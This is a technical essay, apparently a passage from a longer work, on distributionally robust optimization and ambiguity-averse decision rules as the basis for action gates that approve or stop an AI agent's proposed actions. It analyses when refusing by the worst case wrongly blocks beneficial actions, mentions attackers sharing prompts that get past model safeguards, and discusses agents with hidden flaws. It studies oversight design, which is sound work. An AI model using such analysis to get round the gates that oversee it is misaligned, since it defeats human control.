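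p × ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.99) ≤ 0.05,

which is about 5.5%. If none of the tests ended in harm, the worst case is zero, however large the radius. The opponent can only multiply the probabilities of outcomes that testers saw, and any multiple of zero is zero. The hundred near misses make no difference.

This is a serious fault for an operator who wants to guard against rare harms. Losses exceed their 99% quantile 1% of the time, so there is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent tests produces a loss above it. As Chen and colleagues point out, every reweighting of those tests then puts the quantile too low, whatever the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that when the data are continuous, a relative-entropy ball around a sample has no chance of containing the true distribution, because every distribution in the ball has to give positive probability to each exact point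 in the sample.

Some divergences do allow unseen outcomes but restrict them too little. If the operator swaps the two distributions in the relative entropy (a version called Burg entropy), a radius of 0.05 gives a worst-case harm probability of 4.9% after any number of clean tests. Gao and Kleywegt object that the radius alone determines how much probability the opponent may shift to a new outcome, however extreme that outcome is.

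The main example is a photograph that a poor camera recorded with too little contrast. The analyst wants a ball around the recorded shades of grey that includes the true ones. The relative entropy between the true and the recorded picture is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 for a picture almost too dark to make out, so any relative-entropy ball large enough to include the true picture also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the true picture, because the camera shifted each shade only slightly, and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true picture and exclude the dark one.

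In *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021) studied a small supply network in which three relay stations rarely fail but any shortfall carries a heavy penalty. Plans based on the observed failure rates needed at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best plan. When data were scarce, planning for the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball did much better, with a radius of only 0.001 and distance measured as the number of stations whose state differs. They also tried setting the distance between any two different situations to 1, which turns the Wasserstein distance into another divergence, total variation. At every radius, the resulting plans were no better than those based on the observed rates. The worst distribution then contained only situations that had already occurred and the collapse of the whole network,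 leaving out any partial failures not yet observed.

Divergence balls do have a practical advantage for chance constraints, because the operator can keep the ordinary constraint and just lower the permitted chance of violation. For rare harms, though, the permitted chance may have to be very low. With a relative-entropy radius of 0.05, guaranteeing a harm probability of at most 1% requires a probability of at most 0.0025%, or one in 40,000, under the reference distribution. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, looked for balls just large enough to cover 25 bell curves with different means and spreads. At a 1% limit, the relative-entropy and total-variation balls left practically no room for violations. Heinlein et al. propose capping the factor by which any event's probability can rise, like the twentyfold cap behind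 the 95% CVaR. In their example, a cap of 2.05 was enough to cover the curves, and it lowered the limit only from 1% to 0.49%. Under such a cap, a harm with an observed rate of zero also has a worst-case rate of zero.

Reweighting makes sense when the tests cover every relevant kind of situation and only the mix is uncertain. For example, a developer may have tested twenty types of task thoroughly but not know how often customers will ask for each. If the developer is worried about a type of task that nobody thought of testing, the ball needs to include distributions that give probability to cases outside the test data.

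### The radius that theory asks for

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, such as 95%. With the same confidence, the worst-case expected loss is then at least as large as the true expected loss for every setting the operator might pick. Their theorem requires independent tests and a distribution whose tail shrinks at least exponentially, which rules out fat tails.

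The necessary radius shrinks very slowly with the number of tests, N, when describing a situation takes many numbers. With m numbers, the radius is proportional to 1/N^(1/m) for m above 2, and to 1/√N for m = 1. Halving it takes four times as many tests in one dimension, about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions, and about 10³⁰ times as many in a hundred. Points in a high-dimensional space are nearly all far apart, so even a large sample leaves most of the true distribution far from the nearest test.

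A finite list of situations does not necessarily help. Subramanyam and colleagues prove a bound for that case. For three relay stations, which have eight possible combinations of failures, the bound gives a radius of 0.51 at 95% confidence after 1,000 observations. That is about 500 times the radius that worked well in their example. If none of those observations included a failure, a planner who used the theoretical radius would still have to allow for a 51% chance that a station is down. With 20 stations there are about a million combinations, and the ball includes every possible distribution until there are about eight million observations.

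The radius needed for the ball to contain the true distribution shrinks slowly as the test data grows, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, explains that this rate is essentially the best possible. It also explains that the operator only needs the worst-case loss over the ball to be at least as high as the true loss, which can happen even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn agree that their radius is too cautious in practice, and recommend tuning it by resampling the data.

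Gao proves that a radius of about 1/√N is enough in any number of dimensions, apart from a small correction. The loss must have a bounded slope, or a slope that changes at a bounded rate, and the distribution of situations must have thin tails. If the operator chooses among many settings, the radius must also grow with the variety of those settings. A yes-or-no harm fails the slope condition because it jumps from no harm to harm, but an operator can replace the jump with a ramp, fix its width before testing, and apply the result to the ramp.

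When a gate judges one fixed proposal and the tests are random draws from the conditions of deployment, Gao's theorem is less useful than Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound that uses only the losses, not distances. Suppose no two situations are more than 2 apart and the steepest slope of the loss is 50, so that losses differ by at most 100. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the radius in Gao's theorem is 0.155, which adds 7.7 to the average loss. Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9. The worst case over the ball is useful when the operator picks the best of many settings, or when deployment will differ from the tests.

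The second case is the usual one for AI systems. None of these theorems gives a radius for it, because they all assume that the tests come from the true distribution, so an operator has to judge how far conditions could drift. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) describes an action gate for control systems that allows an action only if the system can still return to states where a backup controller keeps it safe. Its guarantee holds if the true distribution lies within a known radius of the assumed one, and the radius is an input to the method.

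The kind of ball should also depend on what is wrong with the data. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) suggest total variation if some records are bad, and a Wasserstein ball with squared distances if the data come from a somewhat different population. For measurement errors of limited size, they suggest a version that limits how far each point may move instead of the average distance. The filter for control systems also uses this version. In the gate example, this version gives a worst-case harm probability of zero for any radius below 0.5 and 10% from 0.5 up to 2, so a small error in the radius can change the gate's decision.

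Şen and colleagues also combine sources of evidence by keeping only the distributions that lie in the ball around every source. This is less cautious than using one large ball around all the data. A hospital with few patients can use this method to draw on the records of a large medical centre whose patients are somewhat different. A developer might combine laboratory tests with logs from an earlier model in the same way.

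### Computing the worst case

For a fixed proposal with known distances to harm, the operator only has to sort the tests, but choosing settings is harder. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball can be found by solving an ordinary convex program if the loss is the largest of several concave functions of the situation. If those functions are straight lines and the distance is a sum of absolute differences, it is a linear program, the easiest kind. Researchers had generally believed that Wasserstein balls led to problems with many false optima, where an algorithm can't confirm that it has found the worst distribution. The convex program grows with the number of tests but never has to list the distributions in the ball, because some worst distribution needs at most N + 1 points. That distribution moves each test to one new place, except for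 one test that it may split between two.

Limits on the probability of harm are more difficult. Changing the settings can turn a safe test into a harmful one, so the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each test. Chen and colleagues obtain an exact mixed-integer program, but a solver may have to search through combinations of these variables, and the general problem is NP-hard. Using a CVaR constraint instead makes the problem easier, but they cite a proof that the resulting solution can be arbitrarily far from the best one, even with a radius of zero. Combining several balls is harder still. For balls with squared distances, even checking whether any distribution lies in all of them is NP-hard, so Şen and colleagues compute upper bounds instead.

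All these convex programs require each situation to be a list of numbers. For a language model, the formula's inner maximum is a search for the most harmful prompt near each test prompt. This search needs a red team because a convex program can't do it.

### Distances between prompts and between agent histories

Subramanyam and colleagues say that under a good distance, situations that are close together should have similar probabilities, and rarer situations should lie further from normal operation than more common ones. Nobody has shown that any distance between prompts meets these conditions.

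The simplest candidate is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which counts the words or word fragments one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents the first method for training text classifiers whose steepest slope in edit distance is at most 1. The method divides the output of each layer of the network by that layer's steepest slope, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), one run of the classifier then gives a limit on the number of edits within which its verdict cannot change. The simple formula requires this kind of slope, but this one belongs to a small classifier, and the classifier's verdict can be guaranteed stable and still be wrong.

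Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. "Delete the test database" is one word away from "delete the live database", while a harmless paraphrase of either may be ten words away. Developers can instead compare meaning by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distance between the lists. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such distances with limits of 0.05 to 0.2 for paraphrases, and warns that the result depends on the embedding model, especially in specialist fields. If another model put the 100 near tests at 0.25 from harm instead of 0.5, the worst case at a radius of 0.01 would double from 2% to 4%. If a model halves every distance, an operator can correct for this by halving the radius. But changing the radius can't correct for differences between models in which tests are closest to harm.

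*OTROPE* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence about the choice of distance. It uses transport distances and data collected with other models to estimate how well a language model would do. Switching from straight-line distance to the sum of absolute differences barely changed its accuracy, and it remained the best of five methods. However, the test changed nothing else and measured average error. The choice of distance could matter far more for a worst case, which depends on a few tests near the threshold for harm.

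Other papers avoid the question by measuring distances between numbers, which is unproblematic. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) trains a language model to be robust within a Wasserstein ball of distributions of a single number, the gap in score between a preferred answer and a rejected one. The ball covers mistakes by the people or models that label the answers, and the paper explicitly holds the prompts fixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) places its ball over the tasks that a model has to learn from examples in its prompt, and describes each task by numerical features.

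For agents that act over many steps, one solution is to place a separate ball around the distribution of possible results at each step, as in the methods that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys. This avoids comparing whole histories, but the opponent can shift the distribution by the full radius at every step. If each shift can move 1% of the probability into harm, the worst-case probability of harm over 50 steps is about 39%.

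The alternative is a distance between whole histories. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach for physical systems, and its result suggests how red-teaming could support a gate. Suppose testers search for harm within a distance r of every recorded history. If the average move is at most θ, then at most a fraction θ/r of the probability can move r or further. The worst-case harm probability is therefore at most

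the share of histories with harm closer than r + θ/r.

In the gate example with a radius of 0.01, a search to a distance of 0.5 finds no harm closer than that, so the bound is 0 + 0.01/0.5 = 2%, which is exact. With a radius of 0.1, a search to a distance of 2 gives a bound of 10% + 0.1/2 = 15%, slightly above the true worst case of 12.5%. The bound holds only if the search finds harm wherever it exists, which red teams cannot guarantee.

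Measuring the distance to harm also takes some knowledge of what harm looks like. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) includes a simple baseline that scores each step of a robot's work. The score is the step's distance from stored successes minus its distance from stored failures, so a high score is a warning. Calculating it requires examples of failure, which a developer with 1,000 clean tests does not have.

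For agents that operate software, it may be more practical to count safeguards, like the count of failed relay stations. A test's distance from harm would be the number of further safeguards that would have to fail. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 tests, one more safeguard would have had to fail before the agent could run a destructive command, and in the other 900, three would have. With a radius of 0.2, the worst-case probability of harm is 13.3%. But if one hidden flaw could disable all three safeguards at once, those 900 tests are also at a distance of 1, and the worst case is 20%.

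## Arguments for and against acting on the worst case

The usual argument for acting on the worst case is that the evidence fits many probabilities of harm without singling one out, and an operator should not act on a probability that nobody can justify. On this view, any distribution in the ambiguity set could be the true one, so the operator should choose the option that does best if the worst of them is true. People who argue this way usually also assume that stopping is safe.

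### Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin rule

The best-known support for the argument is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A person picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but many prefer the urn with the known mix. No probabilities fit this preference, because red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and do not want to change.

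Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed a theory of this behaviour in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They kept most of the conditions behind expected utility but weakened independence, the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which one a person prefers. Their weaker condition, certainty-independence, applies only when the third gamble offers the same known odds in every state of the world.

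Gilboa and Schmeidler also added a condition called uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two gambles, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. With the unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Under independence, that mixture is worth no more than a bet on red. Uncertainty aversion allows it to be worth more, because the two bets hedge each other.

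They proved that anyone who meets their conditions acts as if they had a set of distributions and ranked every option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Kuhn and colleagues describe this rule, called maxmin expected utility, as a theoretical foundation of DRO, and cite evidence that avoiding unknown odds is widespread, even among rhesus macaques choosing between gambles for juice. But a preference being widespread is not a good enough reason to build it into a deployment gate.

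The theorem doesn't specify which distributions belong in the set. The set could contain only one, in which case the person maximises expected utility, and it doesn't have to contain every distribution the person considers possible. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) wanted a model that separates what people believe from how much they dislike not knowing the odds. In the maxmin model, a large set could reflect either poor information or a strong dislike of uncertainty. An operator therefore can't cite the theorem as a reason to include every distribution that fits the evidence.

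### From "no single probability" to "the worst one"

Evidence often doesn't single out one probability. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The answers ranged from 25% to 53%, and for a woman with similar readings they ranged from 11% to 27%. The statistics on heart disease are far better than any an AI developer has on rare harms. Gilboa and Marinacci ask why someone who picked a probability arbitrarily should base important decisions on it rather than admit to not knowing.

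This is a good argument against treating 0.0038 as exact, but it doesn't show that the developer should act as if the harm probability were 0.2. Suppose the developer can't defend a weight of 1% on the bad theory but is confident that the weight is between 0.1% and 10%. If the other two theories keep their relative weights, the average harm probability lies between 0.002 and 0.022. A developer who plans for the highest of these averages uses 0.022, about a ninth of the 0.2 they would use if they ignored the weights.

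Acting on the worst case ignores the theories' weights, so the decision can depend on a very unlikely theory. Suppose the highest harm probability under any of three theories is 0.2, and a reviewer adds a fourth theory with a harm probability of 0.5 and an agreed weight of one in a million. The weighted average hardly changes, but the worst case rises to 0.5. A hundred harmless trials would almost rule out the new theory, but the worst case would stay at 0.5 until someone removed that theory from the set. Anyone who can add theories to the set can therefore block a deployment by adding one with a high enough harm probability.

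Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, deal with an extreme version of this problem. They let a small share ε of the distribution be anything at all. The worst-case expected loss is then

(1 − ε) × the average loss + ε × the largest possible loss.

Suppose an agent has an average loss of 4 and a largest possible loss of 100. If a fraction ε of cases can change arbitrarily, the worst-case average loss is 4.96 when ε is 1%. It rises to about 10,000 if the largest possible loss is a million, and it is infinite if losses have no upper limit, however small ε is. The proposed remedy is to find a region that holds most of the data, allow arbitrary changes only inside it, and set a separate bound on the contribution of everything outside.

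### Where the set ends

Any such remedy requires someone to decide which theories belong in the set. The usual reason for leaving a theory out is that it is too improbable, which is the kind of probability judgement the worst-case argument was supposed to avoid. On the three-theory belief, with a threshold of 0.02, the gate returns "stop" if the set includes the theory at 0.2 and "go" if it doesn't.

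A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that deciding whether to include a theory takes less knowledge than giving it an exact weight. This is true, and it helps when the theories near the cutoff imply similar risks, but it helps much less when the doubtful theory implies a risk twenty times the next highest. If the developer's weight on that theory rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the average risk rises by 0.0004. But if the set excludes theories with a weight below 1%, the same change raises the worst case from 0.01 to 0.2.

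Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem* that people choose conventional confidence levels, such as 95%, without looking at the data or the losses, so there is no reason to expect these levels to lead to good decisions.

### Refusing can also do harm

Suppose an agent proposes to install an emergency security patch on a hospital's server. The patch causes an outage with probability 0.001, 0.01 or 0.2, depending on which of the three theories is true, and an outage causes a loss of 200. The expected loss from installing the patch is between 0.2 and 40. A worst-case gate based only on the action's harm probability stops the patch at any threshold below 0.2.

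Without the patch, attackers may break in. The operator can say only that the probability is between 0.01 and 0.3. A break-in would also cause a loss of 200, so the expected loss from refusing is between 2 and 60. The highest expected loss is now 40 for going ahead and 60 for refusing, so acting on the worst case now means going ahead.

The worst-case decision flips back to refusing the patch if the operator thinks the break-in probability is at most 0.15, because the worst-case loss from refusing is then only 30. This second reversal is harder to defend. Weighting the three theories gives the patch an average expected loss of 0.76, while refusing it has an expected loss of at least 2. A worst-case gate would still refuse the patch, because it compares the worst theory about the patch with the worst theory about the attackers and ignores how likely either is.

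Philosophers and economists had a similar dispute in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they should follow maximin and choose the rules under which the worst-off people do best. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average utility.

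In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi described someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York who gets a much better offer in Chicago. Taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. Anyone who follows maximin has to stay in New York, however safe flying is, and by the same reasoning can never cross a street.

Rawls recommended maximin only for cases in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would find the worst results of the other options intolerable. He also replied that the principle was meant for designing institutions on a large scale. Harsanyi found it strange that the right principle should depend on the size of the decision.

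Harsanyi seems right about size, but Rawls's three conditions are a useful test of when a gate should act on the worst case. A routine agent action meets none of them. Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a pathogen could meet the conditions about probabilities and intolerable results. The remaining condition, that the forgone gains matter little, is much harder to judge because those gains might include new medicines.

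### Plans that fall apart halfway

A gate that decides in stages faces a different problem. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Suppose that between 15 and 45 are blue. A bet on blue or green has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, while the chance for a bet on red or green could be as low as 1/2, so someone who follows the worst-case rule bets on blue or green.

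An assistant then looks at the ball and announces that it is not green. The blue-or-green bet now wins only if the ball is blue, which could have a chance as low as 15 in 45, or 1/3. The red-or-green bet wins only if the ball is red, which has a chance of at least 30 in 75, or 0.4, so the worst-case chooser wants to switch to it. Both bets would have won if the ball had been green. The chooser therefore abandons the original plan in every case where the choice matters.

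Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider such behaviour irrational. A chooser who foresees the switch would give up as much as a sixth of the prize to avoid hearing the announcement, because hearing it would lead them to swap a bet with a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning for one that, judged in advance, guarantees only 1/2. A chooser who doesn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the blue-or-green bet and then switch to the red-or-green bet, which they could have had for nothing.

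Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that the last result is irrational but defends turning down free information. If people can commit to a plan, free information never makes them worse off, because they can plan to ignore it. The chooser in the example turns the information down only because they have no other way to keep to the plan. In Siniscalchi's view, anyone who wants to allow every attitude to unknown odds must give up either sticking to plans or judging each situation only by what can still happen.

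A developer can write down before a test what it will do after each result. The drawback is that past choices then affect present ones. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a fee that the chooser has already paid and can't recover changes which colour they should bet on.

Epstein and Schneider solve this by enlarging the set so that it contains every combination of one distribution's odds for the next step with another's odds for the steps after that. They call such a set rectangular. For the urn, this means taking the chance of green from one possible mix and the split between red and blue from another. The chooser then never wants to switch.

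Everyone knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, but the repair enlarges the set to include distributions in which the chance of red is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.56. The blue-or-green bet now guarantees only a 0.44 chance of winning, against 0.5 for red-or-green, so the chooser starts with red-or-green, which seemed the worse bet before. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is therefore a problem in the urn example. The repair also depends on what people will learn and when. If the assistant were going to say whether the ball was red, the original set would not have needed enlarging.

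The repair is unnecessary if the operator's knowledge is specified separately for each step, for example as a range for each action's harm probability that stays the same whatever happened earlier, because the set is then already rectangular. A separate Wasserstein ball for every step of an agent's work also gives a rectangular set. A gate that uses such a set is consistent, but its worst case gets worse with every step.

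### When an opponent chooses the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein have another explanation for why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet often knows more about it or can change the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. People then carry this habit into a laboratory where nobody can tamper with the urn.

If this explanation is right, the urns are weak evidence for worst-case gates in general, but it supports such gates where there is an opponent. People who want to misuse an AI model search for prompts that get past its safeguards, and they share the ones that work. The prompts that arrive after release will therefore shift towards the model's weak points. This makes the worst distribution close to a forecast, so a low frequency of failures in testing gives little reassurance. The limits of the set of distributions also become easier to defend, because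 they depend on what attackers can do, which testers can investigate. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because no opponent chooses whether an agent has a hidden flaw that makes it delete files.

### Rules between the average and the worst case

Ellsberg wrote that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though he did not think they expect the worst. A gate can do this by moving a little weight to the worst theory. On the three-theory belief, combining 95% of the average with 5% of the worst case gives 0.95 × 0.0038 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0136.

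In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed combining the best and worst cases. If the worst case gets a share h, the gate compares 0.2h + 0.001(1 − h) with the threshold. With h = 0.1, the result is 0.0209. This rule requires no weights on the theories, but it ignores everything between the two extremes, and a fringe theory can still determine the worst case.

Klibanoff and colleagues do use the weights. Their rule, smooth ambiguity aversion, takes the expected result under each theory, passes it through a curve that makes bad results count for more, and then averages over the theories. With an exponential curve and a harm that counts as a loss of 1, the adjusted harm probability is

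(1/α) × ln(0.90e^(0.001α) + 0.09e^(0.01α) + 0.01e^(0.2α)),

where α measures how much the operator dislikes uncertainty about the theories. It is close to the average, 0.0038, when α is near zero. It rises to 0.0079 at α = 10, 0.023 at α = 20 and 0.154 at α = 100, and it approaches the worst case, 0.2, as α grows without limit.

The formula resembles the exponential risk-adjusted value, but it averages out chance variation within each theory before applying the curve, so only disagreement between theories adds a penalty. A known harm probability of 0.0038 therefore counts as better than the three-theory belief, even for a single action. Nichols and Zeckhauser would call this a mistake because the overall chance of harm is the same in both cases.

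The smooth rule handles fringe theories well if α is moderate. At α = 10, adding the one-in-a-million theory, with its estimate of 0.5, raises the result by only about 0.00001. At α = 100, it raises the result from 0.154 to 0.362, so the fringe theory still matters greatly to a very cautious operator. The rule also needs weights on the theories, which proponents of the worst-case rule consider unjustifiable. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a foundation for cases in which the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true distribution. A harm rate that would become clear over many actions fits this condition.

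Making decisions in stages narrows the choice of curve for the smooth model. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study people who plan consumption over time by working backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Under a standard assumption, these people's aversion to unknown odds must stay the same when every result improves by the same amount. The exponential curve has this property in the smooth model. Even so, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth rule avoids reversals only under a condition similar to Epstein and Schneider's.

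Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1951, counts the harm of refusing from the start. The regret of an option under a theory is how much worse it does than the best option would if that theory were true. With B = 1 and H = 200 as before, going ahead on the three-theory belief has a regret of 39 if the bad theory is true. Stopping has a regret of 0.8 if the safest theory is true. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so the gate stops. In general, if stopping has a known result, the gate returns go when

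(lowest harm probability + highest harm probability)/2 ≤ B/H.

This is the Hurwicz rule with equal weight on the best and worst cases. The midpoint here is 0.1005, so minimax regret allows some actions that the worst-case rule rejects, but it is still far more cautious than deciding by the average.

| Rule | Three-theory belief | Two-theory belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0038 | 0.0090 |
| 95% average, 5% worst case | 0.0136 | 0.0185 |
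| Smooth, α = 10 | 0.0079 | 0.0235 |
| Hurwicz, h = 0.1 | 0.0209 | 0.0209 |
| Minimax regret | 0.1005 | 0.1005 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.02, only the smooth rule treats the two beliefs differently. It allows the action under the three-theory belief and stops it under the two-theory belief, where the bad theory has four times the weight. The last three rules give both beliefs the same score because they don't use weights.

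A defect of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen and nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose going ahead gains 10 if an agent is sound and loses 8 if it has a flaw, while stopping gains nothing either way. The maximum regret is 8 for going ahead and 10 for stopping, so the gate returns go. If the gate can also choose an audit, which loses 5 if the agent is sound and gains 5 if it has a flaw, the maximum regret becomes 13 for going ahead, stays at 10 for stopping, and is 15 for the audit, so the gate returns stop.

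### The worst case as a price for robustness

Gotoh and colleagues defend DRO without asking anyone to believe in the worst distribution. They start with a set that contains only the reference distribution and let it grow. The rate at which the worst-case expected loss rises at the start is the option's sensitivity to error. For small sets, the worst-case expected loss is approximately

average loss + a factor that grows with the radius × sensitivity.

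Minimising the worst case therefore trades average performance against sensitivity, and the radius of the uncertainty set determines how much weight sensitivity gets. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss if the set is defined by a smooth divergence such as relative entropy, and the gap between the largest and smallest possible losses if it is defined by total variation.

For example, one agent loses 100 with probability 0.04, for an average loss of 4, and another always loses 6. Within a small total variation radius ε of these estimates, the worst-case average loss is 4 + 100ε for the first agent and 6 for the second. An operator who sets ε above 0.02 picks the second agent, accepting an extra average loss of 2 for a result that does not depend on the estimated failure rate. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting average loss against sensitivity for a range of radii and choosing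 from the plot.

They also warn that different sets can lead to opposite decisions, such as ordering more stock or ordering less. Protecting a decision against errors in one tail of the distribution can make it more vulnerable to errors in the other.

This is probably the best answer to the objection about arbitrary edges. The operator can justify the radius by how much average performance it gives up, and no longer has to claim that it marks the limit of what is possible. The answer works less well for a hidden flaw, because the approximation holds for small errors and the difference between a harm probability of 0.001 and one of 0.2 is too large. A gate with one fixed proposal also has no range of designs to plot, since the only options are to go ahead or stop. There the radius acts as a safety margin, and the people who set it have to say how much benefit they would give up for it.

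## An action gate that follows the most cautious plausible theory

A worst-case gate with a fixed list of theories cannot learn from harmless trials. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an action gate whose list shrinks or grows with the evidence. The gate leaves out theories that the data have made improbable and judges each action by the most dangerous theory that remains.

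### Theories, weights and a bound for independent data

A theory here is a probability distribution over what the system might observe, such as the state of a computer after each command. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the gate multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for every proposed action.

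Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members all fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. Averaging the members' estimates of harm may underestimate the risk, because the others can outvote the member who is right, but acting on the highest estimate cannot. Bengio and colleagues' bounds extend this idea to members who are not equally credible.

The simplest version picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. If the observations are independent draws from one true distribution and the true theory is on the list, enough data will give the true theory the highest posterior weight. From then on, the chosen theory has at least as high a product as the true theory but no more weight, so its harm probability is at least as high as the true one.

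For the three-theory belief, the products are 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009, 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 and 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The third is the largest, so the gate uses 0.2. If the developer then runs the action four times in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and nothing goes wrong, the products become about 0.00090, 0.00086 and 0.00082 before rescaling. The first is now the largest, so the gate's figure drops from 0.2 to 0.001. Yet if the bad theory is true, there is still a 41% chance of four harmless trials in a row.

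That doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the bound holds after some number of observations. Nobody operating the gate can tell whether they have made enough observations. The number needed may be very large if two theories predict nearly the same observations but different amounts of harm.

### A bound for an agent that changes its own data

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one, but Bengio and colleagues show that its probability is unlikely to fall close to zero.

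The argument uses 1/w, where w is the weight on the true theory. Each observation multiplies 1/w by the probability that the weighted mix of theories gave to that observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. To average this factor over the possible observations, we multiply it by the true theory's probabilities, which cancel. This leaves a sum of the mix's probabilities, which is at most 1, so 1/w does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight on the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior weight.

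To decide which theories to keep, the gate ranks them by posterior weight and adds up the weights from the top. A theory stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the running total, which includes that weight. The gate then takes the highest harm probability among the theories in the set.

For the three-theory belief, the shares are 0.90/0.90 = 1, 0.09/0.99 = 0.091 and 0.01/1 = 0.01. For the two-theory belief, they are 1 and 0.04.

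| α | Three-theory belief | Two-theory belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step. While it is in the set, the gate's figure is at least the true harm probability for any action the agent might propose.

This gives α a meaning that the radius of a ball often lacks. Suppose the developer starts with the three-theory weights as the prior and wants 95% confidence even if the bad theory is true. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With α just under that limit, removing the bad theory from the set takes fourteen harmless trials in a row, which have a 4.4% chance of happening if that theory is true. With α = 0.005, four harmless trials remove it, and the theorem guarantees only 50% confidence.

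Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that needs no set. This bound is the highest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In this example it is 0.002/0.0005 = 4, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

The set removes one objection to worst-case rules, since a fringe theory with a weight of one in a million no longer blocks an action unless α is tiny. But the result now depends on how finely the analyst divides the theories. Suppose the safest theory has a weight of 0.90 and a harm probability of 0.001, and the remaining 0.10 is split among ten versions of a hidden flaw, each with a weight of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.2. Each version has a share of about 0.01. With α = 0.05, the set excludes all ten and the gate reports 0.001, although there is a 10% chance that one of them is true. The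 average harm probability is 0.0209 and the 95% quantile of belief is 0.2, so both of the other rules would stop the action at a threshold of 0.02. This gate would have stopped it too if the analyst had described the flaw as a single theory. The theorem still holds, because each version has a smaller prior weight and so requires a smaller α. But a hidden flaw in an AI agent could take thousands of forms, and an α small enough for all of them would keep almost every alarming theory in the set.

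### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the gates on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. There were ten arms, each with ten features that were either present or absent. An arm's average reward was the number of features it had from a hidden list. The agent knew which features each arm had but had to infer the list from noisy rewards, starting with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists.

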